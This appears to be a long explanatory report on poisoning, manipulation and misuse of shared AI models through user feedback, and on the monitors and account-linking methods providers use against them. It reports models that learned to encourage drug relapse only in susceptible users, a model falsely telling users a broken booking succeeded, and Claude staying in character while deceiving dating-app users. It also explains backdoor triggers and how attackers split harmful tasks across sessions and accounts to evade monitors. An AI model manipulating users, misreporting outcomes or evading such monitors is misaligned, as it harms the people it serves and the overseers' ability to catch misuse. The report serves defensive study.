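Harder attack goals seem to need more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in a model's early training data to make an agent take a harmful action when a particular trigger appeared. The effect survived later clean training, and it was stronger in larger models trained on the same number of poisoned documents. But when the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents 200-fold, to 2,500, the success rate of one version of the attack fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.

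Nor does a constant number hold for every kind of poisoning. In tests by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, success depended on the percentage of poisoned data: 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at damage to a model's general quality instead of a planted behaviour. They measured how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text, and found that the relative loss Δ follows

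Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. So for this kind of damage, the same number of bad documents does less harm in a larger collection.

The two patterns are compatible. Almost every clean document helps a model predict ordinary text, so clean data makes up for general damage. Hardly any clean documents mention a particular odd phrase or invented animal, so clean data does little to correct what the model learns about them. An attacker with few resources will therefore probably do best with a narrow target, which is also the hardest kind for the company to notice.

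### Users whose feedback rewards manipulation

A small group can also change a shared model without meaning to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the ratings of simulated users, some of whom gave a thumbs-up to harmful answers. In one setting, users talked to the assistant as they might to a therapist, and susceptible users rated it highly if it encouraged a destructive wish, such as returning to drugs. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage such wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

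The training formula allows this because the context C may contain signs that a user is dependent and easily persuaded. The model can then learn one answer for such contexts and another for the rest. The change is in the shared weights, but only people who resemble the susceptible group get the harmful answers.

Averages across all users hide this pattern. If a model gives harmful advice to 60% of the susceptible 2% of users and to nobody else, only 1.2% of users overall get it. In the study, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

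Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harm only a little in the therapy setting. It also improved scores on the standard tests, which could mislead a company into thinking the problem was solved. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked somewhat better. But in a travel-booking task where the booking tool was broken, the model trained with this filter learned to talk users out of the trip, whereas without the filter it had learned to tell them that their booking had succeeded.

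Language models played all the users, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how many real people would rate answers this way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later studied real users in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. So the incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated exists to some degree, although Sharma and colleagues did not show that any model had learned to target the users who provide it.

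Training on real reactions has also had smaller, less serious effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn more "love" reactions. Users had often given these reactions to affectionate goodbyes, and although no one was attacking the chatbot, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version.

Some developers have since become more careful with such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, gives several reasons not to train directly on predicted thumbs-ups. Users tend to skip the button when the assistant asks a useful question and press it after the final answer, or out of politeness at the end of a chat. The developers use the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. This limits how much any group of raters can change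 the model, whether its members are malicious, vulnerable or just being polite.

### When a model memorises what a user wrote

A model trained on a user's words can reveal them to other people. Chua, Huang and colleagues warn in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) that a model trained on sensitive text may memorise some of it, and that someone could later extract it. They cite earlier research by Carlini and colleagues, which also found that larger models memorise more.

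Suppose Ana mentions her ten-digit phone number in many of her chats. A model that has never seen the number has about a one in ten billion chance of producing it, even if asked for it. Each time training uses a chat that contains the number, the digits become more likely to follow her name. If the model eventually has a 90% chance of getting each digit right, given the digits before it, its chance of producing the whole number is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ben may then get the number by typing the right opening words, perhaps by accident.

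A rating can have the same effect, because training reinforces everything in a highly rated answer. If the assistant drafts a letter with Ana's address at the top and she gives it a thumbs-up, training on that rating reinforces the address as well as the prose.

Because the number is in the weights, the access rules that protect a memory store don't protect it, and deleting Ana's chats won't remove it. The company has to prevent the memorisation, either by removing such details before training or by limiting how much the model can learn from any one person.

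### Checking the feedback and the new model

Filtering is the obvious first defence against poisoned ratings. In the attack involving the invented animal, the false claim came from the user's own message, so a company could discard ratings of answers that only repeat what the user supplied. That would also discard honest feedback from people who wanted a text corrected or translated, and it would miss subtler attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data filters and related defences against their own attack, and none reliably stopped it. Audits of the trained model sometimes revealed that something was wrong.

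The company can also test each new model on questions it has kept out of training, but the results depend heavily on which questions it chooses. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed while the model learned to treat wags as real. A question about wags would have exposed the attack, but the company would have no reason to include one.

A company can avoid this problem by choosing its test questions from the feedback itself. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's answers to the kinds of prompts it trained on, because that is where the learned behaviour appears. If a hundred ratings praise claims about one clinic, the company can ask the old and new models about that clinic and compare their answers. Testing for manipulation may require human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes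 experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measured changes in people's beliefs and decisions as well as what the model said.

All this takes time, which is a reason to delay the release. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned data before the defender examines the data and the finished model. A company loses much of this advantage if it releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done. Quick releases also let attackers see whether their ratings are working and adjust the next batch.

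### Limiting what each account can contribute

A company that can't tell good feedback from bad can still limit each account's influence, most simply by capping the number of examples it takes from each one. A cap would affect few ordinary users, because contributions are usually very uneven. In the emails from the energy company Enron that Chua and colleagues used, the typical sender contributed two emails and the most prolific contributed 5,049. A cap of ten would keep both of the typical sender's emails and remove 99.8% of the most prolific sender's.

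Capping the number of emails per sender discards useful data, but not much in this case. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. With no privacy protection beyond the cap, perplexity was 23.0 with two emails per sender, 19.9 with five and 19.5 with ten.

Even a few examples can have a large effect if they are unusual enough, so a company can also limit how far each user moves the weights. This is called clipping. For each training step, the software works out the change g that a user's examples call for on average. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit C, the software shortens it:

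ĝ = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).

With a limit of C = 1, clipping shortens a user's change of length 8 to 1 and leaves a change of length 0.5 as it is. The same limit applies in each step whether the user sends five ratings or thousands. But clipping doesn't alter a change's direction, so small changes in the same direction can still add up over many steps.

### User-level differential privacy

Caps and clipping limit a user's influence but don't measure how much remains. Differential privacy puts a mathematical bound on that influence by adding random noise to the clipped changes before applying them, which makes any one person's effect hard to distinguish from chance.

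Let D be the training data and D′ the same data without anything from one user. Let A be the training procedure, including its random choices, and S any set of models it might produce, such as all those that reveal Ana's phone number. User-level differential privacy requires that, for every user and every S,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

and that the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The parameter ε limits how much one user can change the chance of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.5 and ignoring δ, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a model trained without Ana's data would reveal her number with a chance of one in 100,000, adding her data can raise this to at most 1.65 in 100,000.

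The same bound applies to poisoning. If S is the set of models that make a false claim about the clinic, a single rival account can raise the chance that training will produce such a model by at most the same factor.

Many studies apply the formula to single records instead of users, which gives weaker protection to people who contribute more. If each record has ε = 0.5 and Ana contributed ten, the bound for all ten is ε = 10 × 0.5 = 5, which makes the factor e^ε about 148. User-level privacy avoids this by treating all of one person's records as a unit.

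The noise makes the model worse, sometimes considerably. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on up to ten Enron emails per sender, perplexity rose from 19.5 without noise to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. Even ε = 8 gives weak protection, because it allows one user's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^8, or nearly 3,000. On book summaries, with each book treated as a user, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1. The exact increases would differ for a current assistant.

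Strong user-level privacy limits what a model can learn from any one person, and better engineering can't remove that limit. If one pharmacist corrects an error that nobody else has spotted, the model can learn very little from it, because the formula applies the same limit to a valuable correction as to a lie that only one person tells. The model can still learn what many people have in common, so cross-user learning suits feedback on style or common programming errors much better than rare expertise.

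### Twenty accounts under one person

The guarantee covers one user, but in practice the software treats each account as a separate user. If one person controls k accounts, the ε for the whole group is kε, so the factor becomes e^(kε). This rule is known as group privacy. The table shows the resulting bound for an outcome that would otherwise have a one in 100,000 chance, again ignoring δ.

| Accounts under one person | Total ε | Largest possible factor | Largest possible chance of the outcome |
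|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.0027% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.012% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 0.15% |
| 20 | 10 | 22,026 | 22% |

With twenty accounts, a limit that looked strict rules out almost nothing. The allowance δ also grows by a factor of about 34,000, so a value of one in a million becomes about 3.4%. These are general upper bounds, so an attacker with twenty accounts might achieve far less, and Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for the usual training method.

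The simpler limits fail in the same way. Under a cap of five ratings per account, twenty accounts can supply 100 ratings, which was enough in the false-news experiment. With clipping, twenty accounts that push in the same direction can move the weights up to twenty times as far in one step as one account can.

A company could set its limits assuming that anyone might have twenty accounts. To keep the factor at 1.65 for the whole group, it would need ε = 0.025 for each account, which would add noise to every honest user's feedback. If an attacker then opened a hundred accounts, the 1.65 limit would no longer be guaranteed.

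Alternatively, the company can link the twenty accounts and count them as one user. The cap then allows five ratings in total, clipping applies to their combined push, and the factor returns to 1.65. Per-account limits therefore work only if the company can link accounts that the same person controls.

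## Detecting misuse spread over sessions and accounts

An assistant that sees only the current session cannot link accounts or count how many people have sent the same request. It can still choose the answer that would be best across everyone who might plausibly send that request, an approach described in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the answer is easy to find elsewhere, so Claude can usually give it. Claude should be more hesitant if asked for detailed instructions for making such gases.

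The reasoning comes down to a comparison. Let m be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, h the average harm from each misuse, and b the average benefit to each honest sender. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − m)b > mh.

If one in 1,000 people who send a request would misuse the answer, refusing is better only when each misuse does more than 999 times as much harm as the answer does good for an honest user. Help with a complaint about a rude receptionist is far below that threshold, while help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people easily exceeds it. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others.

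The calculation gives the same answer for each of the twenty letters about the clinic, because nearly everyone who asks for such a letter has a real complaint. But m is only estimated from what people in general are likely to want. When one rival sends most of a week's requests about a clinic, the true value of m for those requests is close to 1.

Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that deploy Claude have their own safeguards. Anthropic can also see patterns across many conversations that a single one may not reveal, and it may use them to write more specific guidelines for Claude. It suggests that Claude can also think about everyone who might send a message to help it respond when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. However, *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models and found that,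 on average, they refused less often when a harmful task was split across separate sessions.

### Monitors that judge one session

A single-session monitor checks a conversation for misuse, in addition to any judgment the assistant makes. One kind, a text monitor, is another language model that reads the conversation. Another kind, an activation probe, is a much smaller classifier that uses the numbers the assistant's model computes while processing each token. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe can check every token with little extra computation.

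Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters to detect misuse of Beam, a model from Reflection AI. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. In new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3. With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced output by 0.6% if it ran on its own graphics processor and by 4.8% if it shared one with the model.

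At the same threshold, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless test conversations but 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A monitor's false positive rate therefore depends on the traffic it checks. A company whose customers test the security of their own systems should expect more false alarms than one whose customers build online shops.

A monitor can flag the right session at the wrong time. If an agent is sending out stolen data, for example, a flag raised afterwards is too late to prevent the leak. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. They gave credit only when the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the harm. For tasks that a user had divided into steps within one session, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached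 an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. But all the monitors were poor at flagging these transcripts at the right point.

### Adding up what one account has obtained

Magnet, the detector Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a record of what each account's sessions have produced. Experts first list the harms to watch for and the components each one requires. For each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which of these components they contain. It does not read the user's requests, because users can give any reason for a request, while the outputs show what they obtained.

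Take a harm with four components. The record of a session is then a row of four bits, with a 1 for each component that the session produced. Three sessions might leave the records 1000, 0100 and 0010. Magnet combines them with a bitwise OR, which gives a 1 in each position where at least one session has a 1:

1000 OR 0100 OR 0010 = 1110.

The account has obtained three of the four components, although no single session produced more than one. If the threshold is three quarters, Magnet flags the account. Another session with the record 0100 would not change the count, nor would unrelated conversations.

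If the user held the first two sessions under one account and the third under another, the records would be 1100 and 0010. The first account would have half of the components and the second a quarter, so both would stay under the threshold. Isak and Dressman tested only single accounts and left this problem to future work.

The evaluation compared Magnet with two other detectors on a balanced set of 336 scenarios. One checked each session alone. The other, a compression detector, kept the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and checked them together. The harmless material included real ChatGPT conversations. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of attacks caught, and F1 combines the two. The last two columns and Magnet's precision were calculated from the published percentages, assuming 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios.

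| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Remembering earlier sessions made a large difference, but the form of the memory mattered much less. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compression detector, which could be chance. Another test filled histories with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up many of its 20 places, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But with 15 copies, the compression detector had higher recall than Magnet, 71% against 62%, so these figures seem quite noisy. The attacks also covered only two kinds of harm, and Magnet can detect only harms whose components somebody has already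 listed.

Another approach gives a language model the user's most suspicious prompts from any point in their history. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, kept up to 30 such prompts for each user. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. Precision still fell as harmless queries made up more of a user's history. Like Magnet, the method works only if the provider can trace all the queries to one user.

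Magnet's record never shrinks, which could cause false alarms for people who use an assistant a lot. If each of the four components appeared for innocent reasons in 1% of sessions, independently of the others, about 0.3% of innocent accounts would have at least three of them after 10 sessions, and 53% would after 100. Real components are probably rarer, or at least a company would want to choose ones that are. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attack histories and found that the detectors' scores changed little. But this mainly tests whether an attack stays visible in a long history, and is weaker evidence of how often a long innocent history looks like an attack.

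Magnet would not catch the scheme against the clinic even if all twenty letters came from one account. Each letter is the same component, and Magnet combines records with a bitwise OR, so twenty letters produce the same record as one. The method suits harms made of different parts. To detect the rival's repeated letters, a monitor would have to count them.

### Comparing requests from many accounts

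Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a stateful monitor that groups requests by their content, whichever accounts they come from. It handles each request in five steps:

1. *Score.* A single-session monitor rates the request and its context for suspicion, from 0 to 1.
2. *Embed.* An embedding model turns the text into numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings.
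3. *Assign.* The software compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of earlier requests. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. *Accumulate.* Each cluster keeps its suspicious requests, ranked by score and without duplicates.
5. *Escalate.* If the request is fairly suspicious by itself, or its cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads it alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. The model then allows or refuses the request.

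In the third step, let e be the new embedding and cⱼ the centre of cluster j. The software assigns e to the cluster with the largest product e · cⱼ, or starts a new cluster if that product is below a set value τ. It triggers a review when the sum of a cluster's k highest scores exceeds a threshold. For example, if k is 3 and the threshold is 1.5, three requests from three accounts, each with a score of 0.55, add up to 1.65 and trigger a review. A single-session monitor set to refuse at 0.9 would have let all three through.

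The monitor also requires k earlier requests to exceed a minimum score, so one alarming message can't make a whole cluster look suspicious. The language model that reviews the evidence is instructed to give more weight to a pattern that appears in several sessions than to repetition within one.

Clustering reduces the number of comparisons needed for each new request. If a million earlier conversations form 10,000 clusters, the software makes 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Periodically regrouping all earlier conversations, as Anthropic's Clio system does to study how people use Claude, would be too slow for deciding on live requests. A language model does the slower review only at the last step, which few requests reach. For about 99% of traffic, the delay therefore stays close to that of a single-session monitor.

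In this process, Ana's requests can affect Ben only through the monitor's decision to allow or refuse his request. But the provider has to keep her suspicious requests in a form the monitor can read later.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic that mixed 50 cyberattack campaigns with harmless sessions of coding and web browsing. In each campaign, several AI agents worked towards one harmful goal in separate sessions. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused anything.

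| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Best single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single-session, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the best single-session monitor at the same rate. At more sensitive settings that caught 85% of campaigns, the single-session monitor disturbed more than twice as many harmless conversations as the stateful one.

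Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. This is likely because harmless requests join the same clusters as related harmful ones and make the harmful ones harder to pick out. It is hard to tell from the table how much the advantage narrows, because the results for the two levels of traffic are at different false positive rates. Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the advantage there could be smaller still.

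The first refusal may come too late to prevent much harm, so the researchers also counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before it. If the monitor missed the attack, they used the attack's full length. At the more sensitive setting, 99% of campaigns had a count of 25.4 steps or fewer, compared with 37.2 for a single-session monitor, but an attacker can still do a lot in 25 steps.

Six people with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters then spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user identities. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in memory long enough to cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters and to remove duplicates.

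Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary attempts to talk a model out of a refusal, because people reuse versions of the same prompt in new sessions and under new accounts. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still get past it.

### How many flags are right

A false positive rate of 1.47% looks low, but most conversations are harmless. In a million harmless conversations, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in

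0.0147 × 1,000,000 = 14,700.

Human reviewers spending five minutes on each of these cases would need about 150 people working a full day. If the errors fell at random, someone who had 50 conversations in a month would have a 52% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as professional computer security testers. Most users would then never notice the monitor, while a few would face repeated wrongful refusals.

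Anyone deciding whether to act on a flag also needs the precision. They can't calculate it from the 65.8% and the 1.47%, because the first figure is measured over campaigns and the second over conversations. One campaign can consist of many conversations, and it counts as caught whether the monitor flags one of them or all of them.

An example with invented campaign sizes shows how much this matters. Suppose there are a million harmless conversations and 10,000 harmful ones, and the harmful ones make up 100 campaigns of 100 conversations each. The monitor catches about 66 of the campaigns and wrongly flags 14,700 harmless conversations. If it flags one conversation in each campaign it catches, 66 of its 14,766 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.4%. If it flags every conversation in those campaigns, 6,600 of its 21,300 flags are correct, a precision of 31%. Both results fit the published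 figures. To find the true precision, the researchers would have to count either the harmful conversations the monitor flagged or the harmless groups it mistook for campaigns.

Magnet's test doesn't have this problem, because both of its error rates refer to a whole scenario. Let π be the share of accounts that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

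In the balanced test, π was one half, R was 75%, and F was 6/168, or about 3.6%, which gives the precision of 95.5%. On a service where one account in 1,000 is harmful, the same detector would have a precision of about 2%. Among a million accounts, it would correctly flag 750 and wrongly flag nearly 36,000. Its F1 score would fall from 84% to about 4%. This is why Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 and report the share of misuse caught at a fixed false positive rate.

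The test produced only six false alarms, so the 3.6% rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even half that rate would leave the precision at about 4%. With precision that low, a flag is a reason to look more closely but isn't strong enough evidence to suspend someone's account.

### Innocent groups that look coordinated

Some false alarms come from real but harmless coordination. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied whether a provider could, using only the content of requests, find a group of accounts that collects a model's answers to train a rival model.

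Khilar's monitor compares the topics of each account's requests with the previous month's traffic and looks for accounts that depart from it in the same direction. In 17 weeks of real chat traffic not used to design it, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none. When Khilar's monitor raised an alarm, nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

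These campaigns were unusually easy to notice because their 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%. When the campaign's share was 2.5% or less, no detector Khilar tried caught campaigns reliably with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Ordinary users set this limit, because a campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group that week. A homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems in one evening, and a company's software can send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar also simulated customers who ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts to see how good the model was. These customers set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as the campaigns did.

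If innocent groups sometimes behave exactly as a campaign does, no analysis of the requests can separate them. Khilar proves a version of this. Let p be the chance that such an innocent group appears in a given week, and α the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. Then any monitor can catch at most a share

α/p

of the campaigns that look like that group. For the clinic, imagine that real patients send a similar burst of letters in one week out of five. A monitor that may raise a false alarm in only 1% of weeks could catch at most 0.01/0.2, or 5%, of fake campaigns. A more capable model would not help, because the letters themselves don't contain the answer. The provider needs some other kind of evidence that differs between real patients and a rival.

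### Signals that link accounts

Information about the accounts can provide that evidence. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment methods, device characteristics, login tokens and internet addresses, which are harder to vary across many accounts than user names. Khilar quotes a provider's report on a real campaign, in which the provider lists shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the signs that the accounts belonged together. But a match on any of these can have an innocent explanation.

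| Signal | What a match may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One person pays for the accounts | A parent or an employer pays for several people |
| Device | One person uses the accounts | People share a computer at home or in a library |
| Internet address | The users are in one place | A university or office sends all its traffic through one address |
| Request timing | One program sends the requests | A company spreads its own work over several accounts |

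*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) looks for coordinated accounts using only the times when each request arrives and its answer finishes. If eight copies of a program take turns using 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request, no more than eight accounts are ever busy at once. As soon as one goes quiet, another becomes active, so the total hardly changes. The number of busy accounts varies much more among 40 unrelated people.

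To measure this, let Xᵢ be the number of requests that account i has in progress and N the total for the group. Khilar calculates

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. If each of 40 accounts is busy 20% of the time with one request, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. For unrelated users, the variance of the total is also about 6.4, so R is about 1. If exactly eight accounts are busy at every moment, the total doesn't vary at all, and R is 0.

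The method works best when another alarm has already identified part of the group. Given 20% of a group's accounts, it ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. Khilar tested it on a live system with 742 accounts and on records from a commercial service, with 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts at a time. Without any accounts to start from, it failed to find certain planted groups in the commercial records.

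Starting from accounts that the provider already suspects reduces false links because there are fewer pairs to check. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts match by chance in one case out of a million, checking every pair produces about 500,000 false links. Starting from four suspected accounts leaves about four million pairs and produces about four false links. Similar requests can also help to extend a list of suspected accounts. In Khilar's earlier study, starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts and adding others with similar requests found 96% to 100% of them, although this test used thresholds and a campaign size that a provider wouldn't know in advance.

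Requiring two signals to match greatly reduces false links if the signals are independent. If each signal matches by chance in one pair out of 10,000, both match in one out of 100 million, which leaves about 5,000 false links in the full search instead of 50 million for either signal alone. But the signals are often correlated for innocent reasons, since members of a family may share an address, a tablet and a credit card.

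Once a provider has linked two accounts, the detectors described above can treat them as one. The records 1100 and 0010 combine into 1110, and Magnet flags the pair. If the provider links different people by mistake, their records are combined too. In the earlier example, an innocent person with 10 sessions had a 0.3% chance of collecting three of the four components. If ten such people share an office address and the provider treats them as one user, their combined record covers 100 sessions, and the chance rises to 53%.

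Timing signals carry a similar risk. The groups that Khilar's method ranked accurately included one that belonged to a legitimate company. Khilar notes that timing shows that accounts share machinery but doesn't show why they share it. A provider that suspended every group with an R close to 0 would cut off some of its business customers along with the people misusing its service.

In the clinic example, account signals are more useful than a closer reading of the letters. Real patients have little in common except the clinic, so twenty accounts opened in one afternoon and paid for with the same card would be strong evidence of a scheme. If the accounts share nothing, the letters are more likely to be genuine, but the provider still couldn't be sure. Khilar warns that a determined attacker can remove network, payment and device signals, and free accounts have no payment method to compare.

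## What providers do after detection, and how it affects other users

When a monitor links twenty accounts, the provider has only a suspicion, and somebody has to decide whether to dismiss the alert, ban the accounts, change the provider's filters, warn other companies or call the police. Several of these steps also affect people who had nothing to do with the alert.

### From an alert to a ban

People usually review an alert before the provider takes drastic action. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, described one such review in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account, and staff then decided whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police.

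If the user seems to belong to a group, investigators look for the other accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. Anthropic likewise tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before acting, because banning a single account out of thousands barely hinders the operator and reveals that the provider has noticed. But the other accounts keep working during the investigation.

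After a ban, the provider can retrain a classifier on the new examples or write a new detection rule, such as one that flags new accounts resembling the banned ones. It can also send other companies "indicators", technical traces such as web domains and internet addresses, to look for in their own records. This doesn't require sharing anyone's conversations, but if an indicator is wrong, several companies may act against the same innocent person.

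### A dating network and a virology platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that promised users real people but mostly connected them to Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people.

No single conversation revealed the deception, and the developer's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

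Anthropic traced the traffic to an app studio in China, which had used many throwaway organisations as well as its employees' accounts. Anthropic banned all the accounts it attributed to the studio and gave details of the apps to Apple and Google. The studio had also used other companies' models to suggest replies for hired workers and to edit profile pictures. Anthropic's records covered only Claude's part of the operation, so it shared its findings with those companies and relied on them to deal with the rest.

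Bans worked less well against a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned at a military institute, and it linked the request to the platform, which had dozens of users. The platform's developers also reached Claude through resellers and fake accounts.

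Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and notified other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The researchers kept reaching Claude through partner companies with zero data retention, which hid the content of their requests. The platform also began using other companies' models for prompts that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic had no way to monitor those models' answers. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names.

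### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", known as distillation, is a common and legitimate way to build a cheaper model. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's abilities without permission. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted campaigns that it attributes to seven Chinese AI developers.

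The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a correctly identified account did not always belong to only one campaign.

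Linking accounts mattered even more with Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which is light use even for one person.

These Moonshot customers thought they were using Kimi. One of them, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, and an engineer revealed working login details from several companies. Session isolation between Claude's users was intact, but the relay let Anthropic see conversations that these customers had meant for Moonshot.

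Anthropic could not always detect the collection of Claude's answers as it happened. It found that another developer, SenseTime, had bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. Intermediary apps had logged these conversations while serving their own users. Real users had sent the requests for their own purposes, so monitoring them would have given no reason to suspect distillation. Anthropic may have learned of the purchase only because SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts.

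Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and the attributions rest on its own evidence. It also objects to copying on safety grounds. Its research found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

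### Influence operations seen by one company

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one apparently in Russia and one in Iran. Both used VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Russian group used an invented person to run a research centre in Latin America, whose local employees seemed not to know who they worked for.

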